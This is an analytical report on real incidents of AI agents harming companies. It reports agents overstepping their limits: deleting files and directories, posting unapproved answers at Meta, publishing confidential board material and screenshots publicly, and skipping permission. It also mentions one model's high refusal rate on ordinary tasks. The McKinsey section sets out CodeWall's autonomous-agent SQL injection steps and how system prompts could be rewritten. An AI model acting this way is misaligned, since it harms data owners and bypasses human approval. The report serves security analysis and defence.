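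Crane stressed that PocketOS had been using the best model on sale, anticipating the objection that it should have bought a better one. Newer models have since deleted the wrong files too. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described a case in which the model mistook a user's home folder for a temporary copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported another deletion that month, but Anthropic's safety system had switched that session to an older model, Opus 4.8. These reports can't show whether newer models make such mistakes less often, because news outlets don't cover the backups that go well.

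### The television series that AI apparently did not delete

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it was moving the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

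Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claims as disputed that same day. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, a backup had failed and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could edit the series again.

Based on public information, the loss at TV4 was not an AI incident. A named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. TV4 might prefer to blame human error rather than a runaway agent, but it is not obvious why, since neither is flattering. As in the PocketOS case, the loss became serious only because the backup was useless.

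### Cyera's 188 cases

To look beyond individual cases, Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, the security press, AI-safety research and online discussions among practitioners. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, leaving 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system had directly harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

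Deletion was the largest group. The study counts 137 cases of what it calls real-world damage, but the numbers in its text and its chart do not match:

| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion of data or code** | 65 | 69 |
| **Systems put out of service** | 30 | 30 |
| **Hidden corruption of data** | 23 | 29 |
| **Money lost** | 19 | 10 |
| **Total** | 137 | 138 |

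The figures in the text are more reliable, since they add up to the stated total. By those figures, deletions make up 47% of the damage cases. Their share of all 188 cases is less certain. It would be about 35% if every deletion is among the 188, but the study's three main categories (damage, exposed data and faulty access controls) add up to 218. Halamish and Tokarev do not say whether this is because some cases belong to two categories or because the categories include cases from outside the 188.

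The collection is also broader than the word "agent" suggests. It includes wiped databases, but also robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers. One of its exposed-data examples, at the repair company Sears Home Services, seems to have been a database left open to the public. Some of the incidents are closer to PocketOS. Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage after an internal agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system, and a user reported that Claude Code deleted much of a Windows drive while running unattended for 40 minutes.

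Cyera sells products for protecting company data, so it gains if customers worry about agents. Its researchers admit that their collection leans towards cases public and dramatic enough to be reported. They expect it to miss leaked passwords and loosened permissions most often, because companies can fix those quietly or never notice them. A deleted database is hard to overlook, so deletions may make up a larger share of the reports than of all the mistakes agents make.

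The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting that December, which it attributes to companies giving agents more freedom to act. That explanation is plausible, but the number of people using coding agents was also growing, as was interest in stories about them. If cases and users both grew tenfold, the risk to each user would be unchanged.

A collection of reported cases cannot give a rate, however carefully the cases are checked. Calculating one also requires a total, such as the number of sessions in which agents had the power to delete company data, including those where nothing went wrong. If there were 65 deletions in a million such sessions, an agent would be safer than many employees, but 65 in ten thousand would be alarming. The companies that run these assistants are better placed to count the sessions than anyone collecting news reports.

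The reports can also overstate what happened. Cyera stopped collecting cases in May, five months before the story that an agent had wiped a Swedish television series. If it had collected cases that October, it would have found dozens of articles about the story, and a reviewer would have needed the later denial to know to exclude it.

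## Meta: confidential data exposed with no attacker involved

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed flawed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. For about two hours afterwards, other employees could open company and user data they were not authorized to see. Nobody had stolen a token or planted text for the agent to read.

Halamish and Tokarev noted that mistakes like this often go unreported. Everything keeps working even when the wrong people can read a file. The Meta case became public because The Information, a technology news site, saw internal messages and an incident report.

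### An answer nobody had approved

A Meta employee posted a technical question on the forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, which The Information compares to OpenClaw, to analyse the question. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee acted on the answer, and this exposed "huge amounts" of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours.

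Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest rating on its internal scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled".

That statement leaves out company data, which the mistake also exposed. It could be true even if some employees opened user data, as long as they did nothing improper with it. Meta can probably tell from its own logs who opened what, but outsiders can't.

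### Who opened the data

Headlines called the agent "rogue", and some accounts suggest that it got past Meta's access controls by itself. For example, the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in a public tracker of AI incidents, describes AI systems "autonomously acting without authorization, causing a major security breach".

The account in which a person changed something on the agent's advice is better supported. ITPro's version is based on The Information's reporting, so the two are not independent, but The Information had seen Meta's incident report. The OECD entry's text is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The entry also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta's tool was only similar to OpenClaw. The Information may have caused some of the confusion by writing in its opening sentence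 that the agent caused the exposure by "taking action without approval", when the unapproved action was posting an answer.

The agent did not break through Meta's access controls, so strengthening them or giving the agent fewer permissions would not necessarily prevent a repeat. An agent with no access to the exposed data could have given the same bad advice. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent did not need privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." However, the person who followed the advice must have had enough access to expose the data.

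A human colleague could have given the same wrong answer, but at least one person would have read it before it was posted. The engineer who ran the agent had no chance to review its answer, because the agent had permission to post and did so. It is unclear whether a review would have helped, since someone who asks an agent to analyse a problem may not know the answer either. Meta's systems also apparently let one employee's mistake expose a great deal of data, which would be a weakness even without AI.

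### Why exposure to colleagues counts as a breach

Meta has tens of thousands of employees, and most of them have no business reason to see a given user's data. Some might look up a former partner or a neighbour if they could. A thief who takes over an employee's account, as happened at Vercel, can open whatever that employee can, so unnecessary permissions increase what the thief can take. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation counts accidental, unauthorised access to personal data as a breach, even if the data never leaves the organisation.

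Bloomberg Law (2026) describes a similar problem with company secrets. In its hypothetical example, a company rejects proposed limits on the data its internal AI tool can reach, then launches the tool. A week later, an intern claims to be a board member preparing for a meeting and asks the tool about acquisition targets. The tool answers with a list from old board minutes.

An intern with that list could buy shares in the targets before the company announced anything. The lie may not be necessary if the tool searches board minutes for anyone who asks.

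### Live passwords, read in full

In November 2026 TechRadar reported that a coding assistant had disclosed live passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which the assistant could not find its configuration file and collected all the computer's variables instead. According to the article's headline, the assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

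Configuration files often hold passwords alongside harmless settings. An ordinary program can pick out the setting it needs, but an assistant that opens the whole file puts every password in it into the model's input. A warning in one session does not carry over to the next unless the software saves it, which could explain how the same mistake happened ten times. In its summary, TechRadar wrote that agents "lack institutional memory".

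It does not name anyone who received the passwords. Most coding assistants run on the AI vendor's servers, so whatever they read usually goes to the vendor, and a copy may stay in the session's record. Even if the company had approved the assistant, the passwords would then be in more places than their owner intended, so the safe response is to replace them.

The story's origin is also unclear. It may have come from a vendor, since TechRadar tagged it with AI Scout, a product from the network-security company NordLayer. In the headline, the assistant "admits" the leak, but that admission is no better evidence than the one at PocketOS.

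The evidence is firmer that assistants leave passwords where strangers can find them. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, and the programmer can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approval in a settings file on the programmer's computer, and if the command contains a password, the file can contain it too. If the programmer later publishes the project with that file in it, the password becomes public.

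InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public projects. It found another 1,160 in shared settings, chat transcripts and earlier versions of projects. Apiiro sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and the count doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked. But anyone can search public projects, so the secrets had left their owners' control.

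### 13,000 screenshots

Coding agents have also published confidential material without an attacker's involvement. Programmers often ask an agent to change how a page looks and provide before-and-after screenshots. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that agents had responded to such requests by putting more than 13,000 internal screenshots on public GitHub pages. The screenshots came from 343 technology companies (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). They included customers' billing records, a console for internal payments and unreleased features.

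Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the exposure to a small gap in GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a proposed code change but could not attach a picture. A person could have dragged the screenshots into a browser window, but the agent worked only with typed commands, so it created a new public project, uploaded them there and linked to them from the private proposal. The programmer saw the pictures in the right place and had no reason to wonder where they were stored.

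Glow reproduced the behaviour in a lab. In a recorded explanation, the agent said reviewers could see the images only if it hosted them elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". This explanation is more useful than the PocketOS confession because Glow could watch the agent discover that the feature was missing and work around it.

Companies had trouble finding the leaks. In 93% of cases, the public project was under an employee's personal username, so a check of the company's own GitHub account would miss it. Tools that search for leaked secrets also usually scan text, not pictures.

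### Cyberhaven's 100 publishing tasks

Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software, published an experiment in November 2026 that tested this kind of mistake. The fullest account is Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026).

The researchers built a simulated company and gave an agent the marketing job of writing and publishing a report on six months of product performance. The agent could read relevant internal documents, some of which were confidential and labelled as such, including board papers and customer data. The researchers ran the task 100 times with five models. In 87 runs, confidential information became public.

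商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Business Quarter gives a combined figure for the three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The figure for the other two follows by subtraction:

| Models | Runs | Runs with a disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Qwen (open-weight)** | 60 | 57 | 95% |
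| **Claude and GPT-6.1** | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| **All five** | 100 | 87 | 87% |

Claude and GPT-6.1 did somewhat better as a pair, but one could have done much worse than the other. A combined total of 30 disclosures could mean 15 each, or 20 for one and 10 for the other.

A run counted as a disclosure if information from the confidential material became publicly accessible, even if the agent had only included a few facts in the report. This definition is fair, since a single sentence can give away an unannounced product, but it groups together failures of very different severity. In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, the agent made entire confidential files public, which is much worse than quoting one sales figure from a board paper.

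It is unclear whether the agents were explicitly told to keep the material confidential. According to 商傳媒, the prompts demanded confidentiality, which would mean the agents disregarded an instruction. Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. Business Quarter's account is more detailed, and 商傳媒 was summarising foreign coverage, so the explicit instruction is best treated as unconfirmed. Either way, the agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

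The researchers also simulated the employee in charge, who told the agent to use its own judgement whenever it asked for permission. A real employee might well have said no, so the setup probably increased the number of disclosures. But in 69 of the 87 runs, the agent had not raised the confidential material with the simulated employee before it became public. A real employee who objected whenever the agent did raise it could therefore have stopped at most 18 disclosures.

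An employee who insisted on reading every draft might have done better, but could have prevented publication in at most 33 runs. In the other 54, the agent published before the user replied. The agent could skip asking for permission, and nothing outside the model kept it from publishing the report until the user answered.

A program did most of the scoring, and people checked 29 runs. They found that confidential information had become public in all 29, which suggests few false alarms, but they agreed with the program's classification in only 26. The three disagreements may have been about the type of disclosure. If the program instead missed some disclosures, the figure of 87 would be slightly too low.

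Cyberhaven has an interest in the result because on 5 November it launched a product for securing data that AI agents use (Cyberhaven, 2026). The experiment did not include the product, so the results are not evidence that it works. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents leak data in real companies, because all 100 runs used one task in one invented company, and the agent, which had been told to publish, had access to board papers. It would help to know how many marketing employees would make the same mistake with the same folder and deadline.

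### Lower rates in broader tests

Other researchers have found the same weakness with more varied tasks. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, built a test called CI-Work, in which an agent must share the information an office task requires and withhold sensitive material found alongside it. CI stands for "contextual integrity", the idea that whether sharing something is acceptable depends on who is sharing it, with whom and why. For example, the payroll department may send an employee's salary to that employee's manager, but not to the whole team.

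LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports that across CI-Work's 125 simulated tasks, leading models shared something they should have withheld at rates between 16% and 51%. Microsoft sells a workplace assistant, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The rates are lower than Cyberhaven's, but the two tests are hard to compare because Cyberhaven repeated a single task that ended in publication, while four of the five kinds of communication in CI-Work stayed inside the company.

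A more capable model does not necessarily leak more data, although LeadDev also draws the lesson that "more capability means more leakage". UKP Lab, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, measured both whether agents shared what a task required and whether they withheld the rest. It rated only Claude Opus 4.7 as both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused to do 41.9% of the tasks.

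### Permission to read and permission to publish

The agents in Cyberhaven's test had permission to read the board papers and to publish a report. The agents that leaked the screenshots could see the internal pages and create public projects. None of them had to bypass access controls. These controls check separately whether an account may open a file and whether it may post online, but they don't usually check whether the contents of a particular file may be sent to a particular place.

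In most companies, employees' judgement fills that gap. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes that employees can use judgement and ask for help when a task falls outside their role. When an agent does the work, the model decides what is confidential, rather than the employee.

The model has to judge both whether information is sensitive and who will be able to see the result. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes joint tests with South Korea's institute in which no attacker took part. The institutes treated a lack of awareness of the data and a lack of awareness of the audience as separate risks. Cyberhaven's agents often recognised that the data was confidential and still put it in a public report. In the screenshot leak, the pictures were suitable for the colleagues reviewing the change but were stored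 where everybody else could see them too. Meta's agent took an analysis that one engineer had asked for and posted it to a whole forum.

Labels on documents are of limited help because confidentiality can depend on timing. A company's quarterly sales figures are secret until the company announces them, but the spreadsheet may look the same before and after. An employee in finance knows the announcement date, while an agent has this information only if it appears in its input.

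Screening every incoming email and web page for planted instructions would not prevent accidental disclosure, because an agent can publish confidential board papers without reading any untrusted content. Outgoing data is also hard to check. Business Quarter points out that a control designed to stop confidential files from leaving may miss the same information once an agent has written it into a new document.

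## McKinsey: an internally built assistant left open to the internet

The consulting firm McKinsey built its own AI assistant, Lilli, and gave it to all its staff. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by CodeWall, a security start-up, got into Lilli's database from the open internet without a password. CodeWall was looking for flaws to report, and there is no public evidence that a criminal found the same way in.

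Lilli's flaws were in the ordinary software around the model. That software stored consultants' questions, Lilli's answers and the instructions that shaped those answers. The model itself exposed nothing, whereas the agents at Meta and in Cyberhaven's experiment exposed confidential material through their posts.

### What Lilli stored

McKinsey began opening Lilli, its generative AI assistant, to staff in July 2023. McKinsey's *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool* describes it as a way to search the firm's research, which was spread over more than 40 collections and would total more than 100,000 documents and interview transcripts. A consultant types a question, and Lilli finds the five to seven most relevant items, summarises them and suggests colleagues who know the subject. It also drafts slides and draws on past client work, according to Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting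 New Technology Take Over an Essential Part*. In a case study, McKinsey reported that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall puts McKinsey's workforce at over 43,000.

McKinsey split the documents into passages to make them searchable. It told The Stack, a technology news site, that it used OpenAI's models to index the passages by meaning, so that Lilli could pick the best ones for each question. A search system like this keeps a copy of the documents' text separate from the original files.

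The stored conversations were probably more sensitive than the documents. McKinsey has hundreds of "data stewards", whose work includes removing clients' confidential details from documents before colleagues can search them, but nobody removes those details from the questions consultants type, such as one about a client's planned merger.

CodeWall says the same database also held Lilli's system prompts. A system prompt is text that the software adds before each user's question to instruct the model how to answer, what to cite and what to refuse. McKinsey has not said why it kept the prompts there, but it was probably for convenience. McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli’s development* describes prompt writing as continual trial and error that software engineers can't do well without subject experts. Prompts in a database can be changed in a minute, without the new software release that every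 change would need if they were in the program's code.

McKinsey built a prototype of Lilli in a week and the first working version in about five weeks, according to its *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. Despite this speed, one of the project's teams was responsible for security before work on the first version began.

### Two hours and $20

The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, is its only employee. The company sells automated security testing, in which an AI agent attacks a customer's systems as a criminal might, so the break-in at McKinsey was good advertising for its product.

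CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, but people had a part in the choice. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for prominent organisations that publish rules for outside security testers, and CodeWall also writes that "we decided" to attack Lilli.

By CodeWall's account, the attack went like this:

1. The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which the software accepts requests from other programs.
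2. Most endpoints required a login, but 22 did not.
3. One of the 22 saved users' searches in the database. It had an SQL injection flaw, which means that the database could mistake part of a user's request for a command. (SQL is the language in which programs give databases commands.)
4. The agent sent 15 altered requests. The error message after each one revealed a little more about how the software built its commands, until the database began returning live data.
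5. The agent combined this with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories. Lilli's software would return a record to anyone who asked for it by its identifier, without checking whether that person was allowed to see it.

The whole attack took two hours and cost about $20 in computing, according to Price. The $20 covers the use of an AI model but not the work of building the agent.

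In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, Edward Kiledjian (2026) finds the method credible but questions the timing. CodeWall calls the 15 attempts "blind", meaning that the attacker cannot see the database's output and has to work it out piece by piece, which is usually slow. Kiledjian suggests that the detailed error messages sped up the process. This is plausible, but CodeWall has not published the requests needed to check it.

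### Why checking the values was not enough

Lilli's programmers had protected the endpoint against the usual form of SQL injection. Suppose the search page sends the server a field named "topic" with the value "steel" and a field named "region" with the value "Europe". (These names are invented, since CodeWall did not publish the real ones.) The server then sends the database a command to add a row to its table of searches, with "steel" in the "topic" column and "Europe" in the "region" column.

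The programmers protected the values in the standard way, with a parameterised query. The program first fixes the wording of the command, leaving blanks for the values, and then supplies the values separately. The database never runs anything in a blank, so if an attacker types a database command into the search box, the database only searches for that text.

But blanks work only for values, not for the names of tables and columns, according to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers. Lilli's software copied the field names from each request straight into the command. The search page would send only "topic" and "region", which may be why nobody thought to check the names. But an attacker can write the request by hand, without using the search page, and replace "region" with part of a database command, which the database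 will run.

The remedy is to check each field name against a fixed list and reject any that is not on it. OWASP says that letting users' requests determine table or column names at all is a symptom of poor design.

Lilli fits David C's contrast between SQL injection and prompt injection. A fix for SQL injection already existed, but the programmers had applied it to only half of each request. McKinsey closed the gap within hours of confirming it.

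Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. He may be basing that on Lilli's age, since neither company has said when the faulty endpoint went into use. The flaw was easy to miss because security scanners mostly test for commands in the values, not in the field names. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not find it.

The missing logins are harder to excuse, because anyone with the documentation could have found them by trying each endpoint. If every endpoint had required a login, the injection flaw would still have existed, but only McKinsey's own staff could have exploited it.

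### What CodeWall counted and what McKinsey disputes

CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March. The next day McKinsey added the missing protection to all 22 endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and took a testing system offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, and McKinsey replied two days later with its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026).

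| What CodeWall says the agent could reach | McKinsey's side | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **46.5 million chat messages** | No evidence that the researcher or any other outsider accessed client data | How many messages the agent read |
| **728,000 files** | The files were stored separately and "never at risk", according to a person close to McKinsey | Whether the download addresses in the database worked |
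| **57,000 user accounts** | Not mentioned in the statement | Why there were more accounts than employees |
| **95 AI configurations, including system prompts** | Not mentioned in the statement | Whether the agent could have changed them |

The figure of 46.5 million messages is believable. Lilli had been running for about 31 months, so that would be 1.5 million messages a month. If half of those were Lilli's replies, staff sent about 750,000 prompts a month, which fits McKinsey's own figure of more than 500,000 and growing. The extra accounts may belong to people who have left the firm.

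Kiledjian mainly objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took. The totals could be counts that the database returned, which the agent could have obtained without reading any conversations. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples. It says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, and it told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to open files once it had found the problem. If so, CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts may both be right. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records the exposure of messages, files, accounts and prompts as alleged.

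McKinsey's statement, like Meta's, is narrow. It covers clients' data but not data about McKinsey's own staff, although CodeWall says the live data it got back included employees' identifiers. McKinsey hired an outside forensics firm, which makes the finding of "no evidence" more credible, but that finding is only as reliable as the logs, and McKinsey doesn't say in the statement how far back the investigators could look.

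The Financial Times describes the 728,000 items as file names, while CodeWall says the database also held a download address for each file. The addresses would be harmless if the storage system required a login, but neither McKinsey nor CodeWall has said whether it did. Some file names are revealing on their own, such as one containing a client's name and the word "acquisition". CodeWall also claims access to 3.68 million passages from the research library. If those passages contained the documents' text, keeping the original files elsewhere would not have protected that text.

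Sources also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey has a disclosure policy on HackerOne, a website where outside researchers report security flaws, and Price argues that this policy counts as explicit authorisation. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the attack as part of McKinsey's HackerOne programme, but says the programme covers "designated" systems. Kiledjian points out that nobody has confirmed that Lilli was one of them.

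He also criticises CodeWall for publishing after only nine days, which left McKinsey little time to check whether anyone else had used the flaw. That criticism is weaker if Price is right that McKinsey read and amended the article and agreed to the publication date. McKinsey would then also have had a chance to object to the figures, though editing the article doesn't mean it endorsed them.

### Changing the advice without changing the code

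CodeWall says the agent could write to the database as well as read it, but does not claim to have altered anything. If an attacker had rewritten a system prompt, Lilli would have loaded the new version the next time a consultant asked a question. The change would not have involved any new code, so a check of the code would not have detected it.

According to CodeWall, an attacker could have used the new instructions to slightly skew financial models or risk assessments. The attacker could also have removed the rules about what Lilli must refuse, or told it to work confidential details into answers that consultants would paste into client documents. CodeWall sells protection against such attacks, but its examples are reasonable.

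An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt has more power than one who relies on prompt injection. In EchoLeak, a stranger's email had to influence the model despite Microsoft's own instructions, and it affected one employee's conversation at a time. A rewritten system prompt would affect every consultant whose questions used it, and the model could not detect that an outsider had written it. Training a model to give the system prompt more weight than outside text, which helps against prompt injection, would in this case make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

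The hacker who attacked Amazon Q also put instructions into the assistant itself, but had to get them into a published release. Amazon could withdraw that release, whereas McKinsey would have had none to withdraw.

Consultants might have caught a crude change to Lilli's prompt. Early in the rollout, the team altered how Lilli split documents into passages, then quickly paused the change when the model began making things up. A subtle change would be harder to spot. Lilli cites its sources, so a consultant who follows the links can catch a false claim. But if the new prompt told Lilli to leave out unfavourable research on one supplier, every citation would still be accurate, and few people would ask about that supplier.

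CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeats this as fact. Kiledjian rightly calls the claim too absolute. Many databases can record every change, and a company can keep earlier versions of its prompts and compare them. Whether McKinsey did either is not public.

It is also uncertain whether the agent could have changed the prompts. The faulty endpoint saved searches, so the software behind it must have had permission to write something, but it only needed to add rows to one table. OWASP advises companies to give each application its own database account with only the permissions it needs, and such an account could not have changed the prompts. Some databases also refuse to run a second command hidden inside the first. CodeWall says its access was unrestricted, but it published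 no test of that claim.

CodeWall reported "95 configs across 12 model types", which covers both prompts and model settings, so there may be fewer than the 95 writable system prompts that many accounts mention. Changing even one prompt could affect every answer if every answer used it.

In Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), Jon Iwry of the school's Accountable AI Lab recommends that a company ask after an incident like this whether anyone altered the model's behaviour. McKinsey's statement covers only access to data, and the firm has not said whether it checked its prompts, though it may well have.

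### BCG and Bain

CodeWall then targeted McKinsey's two main rivals with its agent because it expected firms building similar tools at the same time to make similar mistakes.

At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the agent again found public documentation, this time for 372 endpoints. One required no login and ran any database command it received. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that it gave access to 3.17 trillion rows of data, most of it bought from outside suppliers, and permission to change it. The endpoint was apparently a tool meant to accept commands from analysts, though not from outsiders, so this was not SQL injection.

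At Bain, the agent found a username and password in a file that Bain's website sent to every visitor. The agent used them to log in to Pyxis, a competitor-analysis system that Bain's clients also use. It then exploited an SQL injection flaw to access the database, which contained 9,989 conversations with an AI chatbot, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*. The agent could also read the chatbot's system prompt.

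Both firms fixed the flaws quickly and played down what had been exposed. Rankiteo's summary of the incidents, *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, includes their replies. BCG said the problem affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data. CodeWall says it also found the names of 399 BCG employees and their client projects, which would be neither anonymous nor public. Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the scope and said Pyxis does not store proprietary data.

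Bain's answer may be true of the data it put into Pyxis, but it does not cover the conversations. In one of CodeWall's examples, a client's employee asked how many customers one company had lost to another. Even if anyone can buy the purchase data used to answer that question, the question itself shows what the client was worried about.

CodeWall found serious flaws at all three firms, which suggests that McKinsey was not unusually careless. These findings don't show how common such flaws are among companies in general, because CodeWall has not said how many other targets its agent tried without success.

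### An old flaw in a new kind of database

The way into Lilli was SQL injection, which has nothing to do with AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI warned about this flaw after criminals used it against thousands of organisations. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* says software makers keep producing it although they have known about it, and how to prevent it, for two decades. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, Michael D'Angelo of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI software, agrees that the flaw was an ordinary one. He says the part specific to AI was the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could have spread.

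It could have spread so far partly because an assistant creates confidential records that did not exist before. McKinsey says that a consultant looking for a comparable case used to spend days tracking down the right experts. The calls and conversations involved left few records. When a consultant asks Lilli instead, the question and answer go into a database with those of thousands of colleagues. A thief who got into an old document store would have had the firm's finished work, but Lilli's database also showed what the firm's consultants were working on and what they did not yet know.

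Assistants that serve customers build up similar records. In early 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found databases with no password that held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the AI assistants of Sears Home Services. Some recordings had kept running after the customer's call ended and picked up sounds from the home. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that researchers had used a weak password to get into the system behind the chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's.

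An attacker who can edit an assistant's system prompt can change how a business behaves without touching its code. The same has long been true of the databases where companies keep prices, interest rates and approval limits. But a wrong price is easy to check against a price list, while a system prompt is ordinary prose that influences answers on every subject, and there may be no correct answer to compare the results with. Prompts are therefore more dangerous to leave unprotected than most settings, and few companies treat them that way.

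CodeWall also used AI to carry out the attack. A skilled human tester could have found everything its agent found, but few would have done the job for $20. CodeWall predicted that agents choosing and attacking their own targets would become normal, and criminals have since begun to use them. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.

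These agents still need a way into a system. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes a campaign in which an AI chose its own targets, but sound configuration protected them. The centre advises organisations to require a login on every service that faces the internet, whereas Lilli had 22 points of access that didn't require one.

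## Why custom internal tools often skip security review

McKinsey's Lilli at least had a project team responsible for security. Many tools that employees build for colleagues get much less attention to security.

A security review is the security team's check of a tool's code, access and data handling before anyone uses it. A review normally starts when an employee asks to buy a product, the company takes on a new supplier, or a product is about to open to the public. Each of these leaves a record, such as a purchase order or a launch date, so the security team knows there is something to check. An employee who builds a tool for colleagues may leave no such record. Vanta, which sells software for managing security reviews, says in *The “builder” boom breaking security* that procurement teams don't recognise automations and agents built by staff as suppliers, so these tools "don’t even enter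 a security review queue".

### A tool built in an afternoon

Suppose an analyst at a furniture retailer has to report every Monday which customers cancelled their orders and why. The answer is in the customer database. She decides to have an AI assistant look it up, and to put the assistant in the company's chat system so that the sales managers can ask it themselves.

The company already pays for the assistant, so the analyst has nothing to buy. If she had asked for a product that did the same job, her request would have gone to somebody who could question the vendor. According to IDC's *Your AI Vendor’s Security* (2026), a good AI vendor can show a buyer how it keeps customers' data apart, what screens a file before the model receives it, and who verifies its security rating, but nobody asks the analyst questions like these.

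The analyst isn't a programmer, so she describes what she wants and a coding assistant writes the program in 20 minutes. If the company had bought the tool instead, it could have asked the vendor for the results of an outside security test. Koul (2026) warns in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that AI agents often recommend insecure settings to non-technical builders because the agents favour the easiest route to something that works. The analyst could reject such a setting only if she recognised it as insecure. She tests the program by asking it about last week's cancellations, and it answers correctly, but this doesn't show what a stranger could make the program do.

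The assistant needs a connector to reach the database. She adds a ready-made MCP server with a configuration file of about ten lines, which gives the program to run, the database's address and a password. Saving the file installs the connector. With a purchased product, an administrator would usually have had to see what the connection could do and approve it. MCP doesn't provide that step by itself. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* explains that the MCP specification leaves consent and privacy to the developers of the software at either end.

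The password in the file is her own. Her job requires access to the whole customer table, so the assistant can read addresses and phone numbers that have nothing to do with cancellations. The database also logs the assistant's searches under her name. If the company had bought the tool, a database administrator would probably have created a separate account for it and decided what that account could read.

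Then she adds the chat system. The 35 sales managers in the channel have never had access to the customer database, but they can now search it through her login. A reviewer of a purchased product would have asked whether it checks each user's own permissions. The channel also includes two people from an outside delivery firm. One database column contains customers' own explanations of why they cancelled, so any customer can write text that the assistant will read. The assistant now has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, although the analyst had a sensible reason for every step.

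A developer building an internal tool, if she thinks about security at all, may well decide that the tool is safe because it is internal. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* describes a common mistake that fits this assumption. The company Backslash Security found hundreds of MCP servers that accepted connections from any computer on the same local network. In an office, that could include a visitor's laptop or a colleague's computer with malware on it. If the tool were about to be released to the public, someone would probably have tested it from outside, which is how an open connection would be noticed. Backslash also said that about half of more than 15,000 servers were dangerously misconfigured, but that is hard to reconcile with its own results, in which the most common flaw appeared only hundreds of times.

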